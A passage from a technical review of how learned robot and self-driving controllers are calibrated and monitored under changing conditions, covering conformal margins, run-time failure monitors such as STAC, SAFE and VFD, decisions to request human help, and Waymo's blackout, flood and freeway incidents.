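When the car planned its whole route at the start, the fixed margin led to frequent safety violations, and generated data alone didn't prevent them all. Both margins with an allowance reached the coverage target in all ten environments, with almost no violations. When the car replanned as it went, it had fewer collisions even with margins that fell short of the coverage target, because it could correct its path. A low collision rate in a closed loop is therefore weak evidence that a conformal guarantee holds.

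Both allowances depended on data from the test conditions or similar ones, so the experiment doesn't show how to handle a wholly unfamiliar environment. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors also raised the computing time per planning step from about 42 milliseconds to as much as 500 milliseconds, which is longer than the simulation's 125-millisecond time step.

### Shifts caused by the controller's own caution

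A conformal margin can cause a shift. Suppose the car shares its track with another vehicle that reacts to it. The car's builders record how the two behave, calculate a margin for predictions of the other vehicle's position, and program the car to keep that much farther away. The other vehicle then reacts to the car's added caution by driving differently, so the recordings no longer describe its behaviour.

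Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied this effect in simulation. Their remedy is to run the car with the new margin, record the vehicles again, recalculate the margin and repeat until it stops changing. To avoid sudden jumps, each new margin is a weighted average of the old one and the recalculated one:

new margin = (1 − γ) × old margin + γ × recalculated margin

where γ is between 0 and 1.

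The process provably settles if L_MPC × L_CP < 1. L_MPC limits how much the vehicles' behaviour changes when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how much the recalculated margin changes when the behaviour does. If the product is 0.5, a 4 cm change in the margin leads to a change of at most 2 cm in the next round and at most 1 cm in the round after that. If the product is above 1, the changes may grow.

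Binny and Dixit compared calibrating once on 1,000 recorded runs with calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs each. A third method also retrained the prediction program in each round. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test. A miss is a prediction whose error exceeds the margin. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision.

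| | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Successful runs | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration made the car so cautious that it took long detours and sometimes got stuck facing the other vehicle. With three, the same procedure made the margin far too small. Engineers therefore can't correct for this kind of shift just by widening every margin.

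The published miss rates count individual predictions, whereas the margin is meant to cover the largest error in a whole run. A run with one miss among many predictions counts as a failure under the guarantee but barely raises the miss rate, so the rate should normally be well below the target. The 40.4% is therefore even worse than it looks. The 0.3% alone doesn't prove excessive caution, but the detours do. The same reasoning implies that repeated calibration without retraining missed its 10% target with three vehicles. When Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, the margins began to change again, so the process hadn't settled.

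### Adjusting the margin during use

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. After each outcome, it adjusts the error rate used to calculate the next margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − mₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, mₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which widens the next margin, and a success raises δₜ by 0.005. Nine successes undo one miss, so about one outcome in ten is a miss over a long period.

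Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a later version that adjusts the margin q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(mₜ − δ)

If no error can exceed B, the share of misses in any W consecutive steps is at most

δ + (B + η) / (ηW)

The proof tracks the margin, which rises by η(1 − δ) after each miss and falls by ηδ after each success. No miss can occur while the margin exceeds B, so the margin can't rise much above B. Each miss beyond the target share leaves the margin higher than it would otherwise be, so only a limited number of these extra misses can occur.

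With B = 1, η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, the limit is 11 extra misses. The miss rate is therefore at most 11.1% over 1,000 steps, but it can be as high as 21% over 100 steps. A car could also mispredict eleven times in a row as it enters fog and still satisfy the bound, because the method controls the long-run error rate and not the risk of the next decision. Even a useless method could meet the long-run target by using an infinite margin nine times out of ten and no margin the tenth time.

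The method also needs quick feedback. A car's prediction of its distance to other traffic can be checked within seconds, but the first sign that a prediction of success for the whole run was wrong may be a crash, when it is too late to adjust.

Huang and colleagues used the adjusted margin to switch between two controllers on a simulated highway. One had learned only to avoid collisions, while the other was also rewarded for speed. A program predicted how close the nearest vehicle would soon be. When the prediction plus the margin exceeded a threshold, the cautious controller took over. All training took place at 20 to 30 metres per second, and the researchers then raised the top speed. Runs ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The table gives the average run length in seconds.

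| | Top speed 30 m/s | Top speed 40 m/s | Top speed 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Controller trained to use the margin | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching between controllers | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The switching system averaged about 24 to 25 metres per second, compared with 29 to 36 for the fast controller, so much of its advantage could come from lower speed. But when the researchers varied the threshold, it drove faster than equally safe systems based on other uncertainty measures, such as ensembles. The controller trained to use the margin as an input did much worse, probably because margins were always small in training and it never learned how to respond to larger ones.

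The long-run guarantee covers errors in the predicted distance, not collisions. For other losses, such guarantees usually rely on a fallback that becomes safe if it runs long enough. Slowing down may be such a fallback on a road, but a drone with a failing motor may not have one.

### A limit on unsafe robot actions

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide whether the controller should act at all. The tests use vision-language-action models in simulated versions of the LIBERO tasks. The software adds random noise to the controller's planned action to produce several candidates, usually eight, and a scoring program picks the best one. Sometimes every candidate is unsafe, meaning it would press on an object harder than the task's limit. Without any check, 8.6% of the chosen actions were unsafe.

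BOKBO adds a small network that estimates the risk of the chosen action from camera images, the robot's position and the task. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot doesn't act. The threshold is as permissive as it can be while satisfying

(unsafe actions carried out) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1)

on n calibration decisions, where ε is the acceptable rate, here 5%. Singh and colleagues split their data at random many times and repeated the whole procedure on each split.

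| Test condition | Unsafe share of actions carried out (median) | Decisions on which the robot acted | Splits within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 78% | 86% |
| Harder version of the tasks | 4.1% | 71% | 81% |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Another group of tasks | 4.4% | 72% | 79% |
| More action noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 84% | 34% |

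The median stayed below 5% under the first three shifts. This is encouraging, but conformal theory doesn't guarantee it, because the test decisions were no longer exchangeable with the calibration decisions. The robot also acted less often under each of these shifts than under the original conditions, so the risk estimate at least partly reflected the change.

Calibration had used noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. The median unsafe share was already 5.4% at 0.21, and it rose to 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The robot also acted on more decisions at 0.25 than before, although its actions had become more dangerous. Operators can avoid this failure because they choose the noise level, but they can't choose an object's weight or a motor's wear in the same way. For noise, Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range than the robot will use.

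Singh and colleagues also promise more than the formula supports. They state the limit as a share of the actions carried out, but the threshold limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those on which the robot doesn't act. With a 5% limit, a robot that acts on 78 of 100 decisions and takes 5 unsafe actions satisfies the formula, even though 6.4% of its actions are unsafe.

Conformal calibration can't make up for an uninformative risk score either. Singh and colleagues also tried disagreement among the candidate actions, which requires no extra computation. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise and almost none with unsafe outcomes. With this score, only 12% of splits stayed within the limit.

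New tasks were harder than most of the other shifts. When Singh and colleagues trained the risk network on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median unsafe shares were 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup. They count the first two as within the limit, but all three medians exceed 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each task helped with familiar tasks, raising the share of splits within the limit from 71% to 93% on the worst one. But each threshold requires at least 19 calibration decisions from its task, and a robot facing a new task has none.

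## Can a run-time monitor tell when the controller or its rating is failing?

A shift can invalidate thresholds and guarantees set in advance, so the conditions need to be checked while the machine is running. A run-time monitor is a program that computes a score at regular intervals and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One kind is the OOD detector, which reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Another is the failure predictor, which reacts to signs of a coming failure. A third is the assumption monitor, which checks whether the conditions behind a guarantee or a confidence rating still hold. If the steering motor in the camera-steered car becomes worn but the car still finishes its laps, only a monitor for the assumption about steering should respond.

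### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested several monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. The controller succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training data and in 41% with boxes of other sizes and proportions. One monitor measured how far the controller's internal representation of the scene was from those recorded in successful runs. Another, called STAC, measured how much the controller's plans changed from one moment to the next.

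| | Familiar boxes: failures caught | Familiar boxes: false alarms | Unfamiliar boxes: failures caught | Unfamiliar boxes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the representation | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

The distance monitor flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successful ones. In the failed runs, its alarm came after 1.6 seconds on average, so it was probably reacting to the box and not to anything the robots did. With familiar boxes, it missed three quarters of the failures, although there were few of them.

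Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, included a test without any shift from the training data. Their controller learned to push a T-shaped block onto a target from only 50 demonstrations, and it failed in 80% of runs because it hadn't learned the task well. An OOD detector flagged 15% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, which is no better than chance. The best of five monitors caught 38% of the failures, with false alarms in 11% of the successful runs.

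### What monitors measure

Many OOD detectors use distance in a learned representation, as RoboART did to predict success rates. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) learns what is normal without failure data. For its logpZO score, a network learns a flow, v, that turns random noise into the controller's representations of normal observations. To score a new observation with representation e, the software runs the flow backwards in one step and measures the squared length of the result, ‖e − v(e)‖². For a familiar observation, the result should resemble random noise, whose average squared length equals the number of values in it (66 in the block-pushing test). Unfamiliar observations tend to give larger scores.

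Disagreement among models is a different signal. Many recent robot controllers produce actions by flow matching: they start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until the numbers form a plan for the next few dozen movements. A network supplies the velocity, meaning the direction and size, of each adjustment. Römer and colleagues trained a second copy of the controller and compared the two copies' velocities at the same intermediate points. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is

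VFD = Σ Δs · s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

averaged over several plans. Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished plan, Δs is the spacing between the points, and v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so disagreement counts most when the plan is nearly complete. The researchers proved that with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

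VFD can stay low even when one controller produces very different plans. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, each copy of the controller will sometimes plan to go left and sometimes right, and the copies agree if they choose each side in the same proportions.

STAC needs only one controller. It suits controllers that plan h movements, carry out the first k and then plan again:

1. At each planning step, sample many possible plans.
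2. Take the h − k movements that these plans share with the samples from the previous planning step.
3. Compute a statistical distance between the two sets of samples.
4. Add up the distances over the run, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

Agia sets the threshold at a high quantile of the totals from successful runs, which limits false alarms for runs like those. The total becomes high when a controller keeps wavering between left and right, so STAC can miss a controller that is consistently wrong. In tests where the robots mostly stalled, drifted off or did the wrong thing steadily, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Agia added a vision-language model that checks the video for progress on the task. Together, STAC and the model caught 93% of failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

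SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small network called a probe to compute a risk score at every step from the activity just before the controller's last layer. The probe learns from complete runs that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. The threshold at each step is the average score of successful calibration runs at that step plus a conformal margin. Training the probe requires failures, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect on a real robot.

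The best signal depends on the controller. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on ten long simulated tasks using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Chance is 0.5. With the controller π₀, SAFE scored 0.87, logpZO 0.86 and STAC 0.58. With OpenVLA, SAFE scored 0.69 and logpZO 0.53. The paper's own monitor, which also predicts the state that the planned movements will lead to and rates the risk of that state, scored 0.87 with π₀ and 0.77 with OpenVLA. With OpenVLA, its alarms came about a third of the way through failed runs, compared with nearly two thirds for SAFE (a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end).

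*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgments that are easier to get, earlier and more frequent tend to be less informative about the task. Signals from the controller itself are the easiest to get, but they describe the controller and are only indirectly related to success.

### Thresholds from ordinary runs

Römer and colleagues tested how well thresholds set under normal conditions work when conditions shift. Their controller, SmolVLA, succeeded in 79% of runs on ten long LIBERO tasks. Seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus reduced its success rate to between 64% and 6%. The rate was lowest with reworded instructions, which they left out of the monitoring test because so few runs succeeded. The other six changes gave 1,800 test runs.

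For each task, the researchers took the highest score in each of 20 successful runs without changes and set the threshold at the 90th percentile. About 10% of successful runs should therefore cause false alarms if conditions stay the same. The results under shift were:

| Monitor | Signal | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | Unfamiliar input | 99% | 65% | 0.67 |
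| logpZO | Unfamiliar input | 99% | 63% | 0.68 |
| STAC | Change between successive plans | 65% | 25% | 0.70 |
| ACE | Spread of possible plans | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| VFD | Disagreement between two copies | 92% | 34% | 0.79 |

All five monitors had false alarm rates far above the intended 10%. The two OOD detectors caught nearly every failure, but they also flagged almost two thirds of the successful runs. VFD had the best balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms, though its results varied with the kind of change.

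| Change | Controller's success rate | Failures VFD caught | VFD false alarms | Balanced accuracy, VFD | Balanced accuracy, logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 90% | 46% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% | 34% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Arm's starting pose | 39% | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Background | 55% | 94% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% | 34% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
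| Object layout | 64% | 86% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.74 |

An operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but how much to raise it depends on what changed. A threshold that brought false alarms down to 10% for rearranged objects would probably still allow too many after the camera moved.

The researchers also ran a real robot arm 152 times with unfamiliar objects in the background, and it succeeded 85 times. They set the thresholds from ten successful runs per task without those objects. VFD caught 60% of the failures and raised false alarms on 13% of the successful runs, while logpZO caught 90% and raised false alarms on 51%. Their balanced accuracies were 0.73 and 0.70, too close to show which is better with only about 50 runs per task. On the task of putting a toy brick in a drawer, logpZO scored higher, 0.71 to 0.60.

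STAC caught only 4% of the real failures, compared with eight out of ten in Agia's test of a robot pushing a chair. The failures may have been of a different kind, with the arm steadily making the same mistake. The two versions of STAC may also differ, because Römer and colleagues describe a threshold on the highest score in a run and don't mention adding up the distances.

### Adding altered runs to the monitor's data

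Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, kept SAFE's method and changed its data. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instructions, ran the controller again, and used these runs to train the probe, calibrate its threshold, or both. SAFECAST is the version that does both. In simulation, they tested it on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus runs each for π₀ and OpenVLA, which succeeded in 64% and 29% of their runs, respectively. They also tested two controllers on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

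Their main score is F1:

F1 = 2 × caught failures / (2 × caught failures + false alarms + missed failures)

F1 does not count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so a useless monitor can score high. If a share f of runs fail, a monitor that flags every run scores 2f/(1 + f). With OpenVLA's failure rate of 71%, that is 0.83. The table averages F1 over nine threshold settings, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, where α is the intended false-alarm rate.

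| | Simulation, π₀ | Simulation, OpenVLA | Real arm, π₀ | Real arm, π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered runs in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. But on the real arm with π₀, every version scored below a program that flags every run, and SAFECAST scored below it at every threshold in the sweep. With OpenVLA, the gain over flagging every run was only about four points. The clearest benefit was in simulation with π₀.

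The paper also reports a "ROC-AUC", which Rajaprakash and colleagues compute over only the part of the curve that their nine settings reach. The AUROC defined earlier covers every possible threshold, so its chance level of 0.5 does not apply here. If the false-alarm rate runs from a to b over those settings, random guessing gives an area of (b² − a²)/2 and a perfect monitor gives b − a. Flagging every run at all nine settings gives 0, because a single point has no area under it.

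With π₀ in simulation, the areas were 0.33 for SAFE and 0.45 for SAFECAST. These are the highest possible for the range of false-alarm rates each monitor covered, though they look worse than chance. Both monitors caught essentially every failure at every setting, so the published F1 scores imply false-alarm rates of about 27% to 59% for SAFE and 13% to 58% for SAFECAST. Random guessing over those ranges would have scored about 0.14 and 0.16. SAFECAST's area is larger because its range is wider. The useful part of that difference is at the strict end, where an intended false-alarm rate of 10% led to false alarms in 27% of successful runs for SAFE and 13% for SAFECAST.

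In the other three settings, SAFECAST raised the area from 0.59 to 0.80, from 0.26 to 0.38 and from 0.55 to 0.67. These figures are hard to interpret without the false-alarm ranges. The largest gain, with OpenVLA, wasn't statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons. The significance tests also compare 30 random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how results would vary with new robot runs.

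The improvement may come partly from having more failures to learn from. π₀'s ordinary training runs included only 16 failures, and the altered runs added 15. Adding further variety, with other lighting, table colours and sentence forms, generally gave worse F1 scores than using only distracting objects and simple paraphrases. Some test changes also resembled those added to the training data, since LIBERO-Plus includes rearranged objects and reworded instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor may still do badly under changes outside its training data, and that adding altered runs doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

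### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that the car's steering error stays below 2 degrees and its camera noise below some level. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to estimate during use whether such a proof still applies:

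1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is enough for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it.
3. Combine these probabilities with a function that suits the logical formula from the first step.

Suppose the proof needs both assumptions, and the monitors give 0.95 for steering and 0.80 for the camera. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Without independence, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.80. A plain average would give 0.875, which is too high in every case. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the calibration error of both the product and a weighted average, but they bound how far the result can overstate safety only for the product.

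They measure overstatement separately because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. Their conservative calibration error is

CCE = max over p of [p − P(assumption holds | monitor gives p)]

If an assumption holds in 70% of the cases that its monitor rates 0.80, the CCE is at least 0.10. A monitor whose confidence is never too high has a CCE of zero or less.

A violated assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. If engineers could verify the car only for a perfect camera, the assumption would be false on every lap, and the monitor would raise constant alarms while the car drove well. Ruchkin and colleagues give conditions for avoiding such false alarms. They use two upper bounds: e₁ on the chance that a real run is safe although the engineers' model couldn't have produced it, and e₂ on the chance that a run within the model is safe although it violates the assumptions. When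 the assumptions fail, the chance of safety is then at most e₁ + e₂. If both bounds are 5%, a violation means at least a 90% chance of failure. In their two case studies, a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

### Testing for a harmful rise in errors

A calibrated rating usually comes with no such proof. It rests on the assumption that the rating will be wrong about as often as before, and operators who learn the outcomes can test that directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a sequential test for this in 2021. It ignores any shift that leaves the error rate acceptable. Testers compute an upper bound U on the source error rate and choose a tolerance ε. After each new outcome they use a confidence sequence to update a lower bound Lₜ on the current error rate. The alarm comes when

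Lₜ > U + ε

Suppose daylight tests show that the car fails at most 12% of its laps, and the operator tolerates 5 points more. An evidence value like N-SCORE's can then test whether the failure rate exceeds 17%. After each lap,

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(y − 0.17))

where y is 1 for a failed lap and 0 for a finished one. With λ = 1, a failure multiplies the evidence by 1.83 and a finished lap multiplies it by 0.83. As before, the alarm comes when the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. (The chance that the daylight bound was wrong comes on top of this.)

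At dusk, when the car fails 40% of its laps, the alarm would come after about 25 laps on average, or about ten failures. If the failure rate rose only to 20%, the test would need about 1,000 laps even with the best choice of λ. Such tests are therefore better suited to monitoring a fleet that pools its outcomes than to protecting one machine on its next run.

The same calculation can test the confidence rating separately from the controller. Running it on all laps tests whether the car has got worse, while running it only on laps rated 0.90 or higher tests whether high ratings are still reliable. At dusk, Rating A from the earlier example still gives every lap 0.90, so both tests raise an alarm. Rating B gives 0.95 only to laps that the car will finish, so the test on highly rated laps correctly raises no alarm, although the test on all laps still does.

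Outcomes may arrive late or not at all. In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues extended the test to data without labels by replacing observed errors with a second model's predictions of them. The test then depends on how well that model works in the new conditions. If it also predicts that the car will do well at dusk, the test will not raise an alarm.

### False alarms per hour and warning time

False-alarm rates per run can make a monitor look more practical than it is. Suppose a robot repeats a 20-second task 180 times an hour and always succeeds. At the false-alarm rates from Römer and colleagues' real arm, VFD would raise about 23 false alarms an hour and logpZO about 92. Even without a shift, a threshold at the 90th percentile of successful runs allows about 18 an hour. To guarantee an average of no more than one an hour, the rate could be no higher than 1 in 180 runs. A conformal threshold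 that strict requires at least 179 successful calibration runs, and the real arm had ten per task.

False-alarm rates per frame are even more misleading. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% means 108 flagged frames an hour, although neighbouring frames often belong to the same alarm.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. In the tests on the real arm, 44% of the runs failed, so most of VFD's alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed and VFD's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 100 runs would give about 3 correct alarms and 12 false ones.

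An alarm must also come early enough. The useful quantity is warning time, the time between the alarm and the last moment at which someone could still prevent the failure. Most studies instead report the time from the start of the run to the alarm. One common score combines this with accuracy:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × [average of (1 − t/T) over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm]

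where t is the time of the alarm and T the length of the run, and a missed failure counts as 0 in the average. Römer and colleagues divide by the length of the task's longest run. On their real arm, logpZO scored 0.64 and VFD 0.58, because logpZO raised its alarms 14% of the way through on average and VFD 51%. But the unfamiliar objects were visible from the start, so some of logpZO's early alarms may have been reactions to the objects that happened to come in runs that later failed. A monitor that flags every run at the first moment scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm.

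Computing time reduces the warning further. VFD adds 89 milliseconds to the controller's 170 milliseconds of planning time, a small delay compared with the full second the arm spends carrying out each part of a plan. Agia's vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the scene could have changed by then. Agia therefore assigned it to slow failures such as stalling, and notes that the combined system detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

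Testers could measure warning time by marking the last moment in each failed run when a person could have prevented the failure. They could then report the share of failures in which an alarm came at least two seconds before that moment, or however long the operator needs to take over. They could also report the number of false alarms per hour at the same threshold.

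## What happens when machines in service act on their confidence, and what do safety rules require?

A low confidence rating or an alarm is useful only if it leads to an action. The machine can continue, slow down, stop or ask a person for help. The best choice depends on how serious a failure would be and how much effort it would take to help.

### From a rating to a decision

Suppose a crash of the camera-steered car costs F = $20 and a person's help with a lap costs H = $5. If the rating c is the true chance of finishing the lap, the expected cost of driving on is (1 − c)F. If help always prevents the crash, asking is cheaper when

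(1 − c)F > H, or c < 1 − H/F

The threshold is therefore 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, the same as in the earlier example with Ratings A and B. If a crash cost $500, the threshold would be 0.99.

Slowing down is a compromise between driving normally and asking for help. If it costs $1 in lost time and halves the chance of a crash, the car should drive normally at confidence ratings above 0.90, slow down between 0.60 and 0.90, and ask for help below 0.60. Stopping costs almost nothing on an empty track, but it can be the most expensive choice at a busy junction, where the car blocks other people.

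These thresholds work only if the rating is right. Suppose the car can only drive on or ask for help. Rating A is 0.90 on every lap, so the car never asks. Its crashes cost an average of $2 a lap in daylight and $8 at dusk, more than the $5 a lap it would have cost to ask every time. With Rating B, the car asks on exactly the laps it would fail, which costs an average of $0.50 a lap in daylight and $2 at dusk. But its requests rise from 10 per 100 laps in daylight to 40 at dusk, because a rating that correctly falls when performance drops increases the demand for help as conditions get worse.

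*VLAConf* tested its confidence rating as a signal to call in an expert. A machine also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck would in that case carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### Many machines, one pool of helpers

The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer specific requests from the cars, whose software can reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

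Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, so these numbers are invented, although the ratio of helpers to cars is similar to Waymo's. Suppose 20 helpers support 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so the helpers can handle 40 requests a minute. Each car normally requests help once every 30 minutes of driving, which makes about 27 requests a minute, and the helpers answer nearly all of them immediately.

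Then conditions change, and each car asks once in 10 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, there would be 80 requests a minute, twice what the helpers can handle. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when

number of cars = requests handled per minute × (D + R)

where D is the driving time between requests and R is the time spent waiting and getting help. Here 800 = 40 × (10 + R), so R is 10 minutes. The cars spend half their time waiting, and about 400 of them are standing still at any moment. Requests have only tripled, and no car has made a driving error.

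A small pool of helpers is enough when cars need help at unrelated times. In normal conditions, about 13 of the 800 cars would need help at any given time, and more than 20 would need it only about 3% of the time. But when a shift in conditions affects every car at once, they all become more likely to ask for help at the same time.

The wait also lowers the best threshold. If each minute of waiting costs $1, a 10-minute wait raises the cost of help in the camera-steered car example from $5 to $15, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Cars that took the queue into account would drive on more often, and the queue would shrink. However, they would rely more on their own ratings in unusual conditions, when those ratings are least trustworthy. On a public road, other people would also bear part of the cost of a crash.

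### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's first account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

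In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline:

- **Noon:** Some signals were already dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began to call cars back to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
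- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some were due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary traffic.

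SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. It reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

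Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this view. The cars recognised most of the dark signals and could cross them, but the company lacked the capacity to answer so many requests at once.

### What tests of single cars miss

If testers had sent one car to a dark traffic signal with an agent free to answer, they would probably have recorded a success. Thousands of repeats would have given the same result, because an agent would have been free each time. The usual scores for confidence ratings (ECE, the Brier score and AUROC) have the same limitation and don't change if 400 other cars are waiting for the same agents.

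To find this failure, testers need to simulate the fleet together with the agents who help it. They could have hundreds of cars reach dark traffic signals at once and measure the longest wait, the number of blocked lanes and the time before the operator notices. They should also check what a car does while it waits. A fallback that starts only when the connection is lost wouldn't help if the connection works but every agent is busy.

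The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could have required freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suspected that a poorly managed queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

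Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert monitors the whole fleet and works without data on whether any car has failed. Waymo can now also mark an area as blacked out, which tells cars there why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also means that cars cross more dark signals without confirmation, so testers need to check how safely they do this.

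### Floods and closed lanes

Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flooded road but drove on at a lower speed, and the water swept it into a creek. An OOD detector that flagged the water would have passed a detection test, even though slowing down was the wrong response.

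Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, according to the US road safety regulator, their software could slow a car and then let it drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

Waymo's cars had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. After several drove into construction zones on 18 May, the company restricted its freeway service and made corrections. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. But on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state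 freeways* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the order will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

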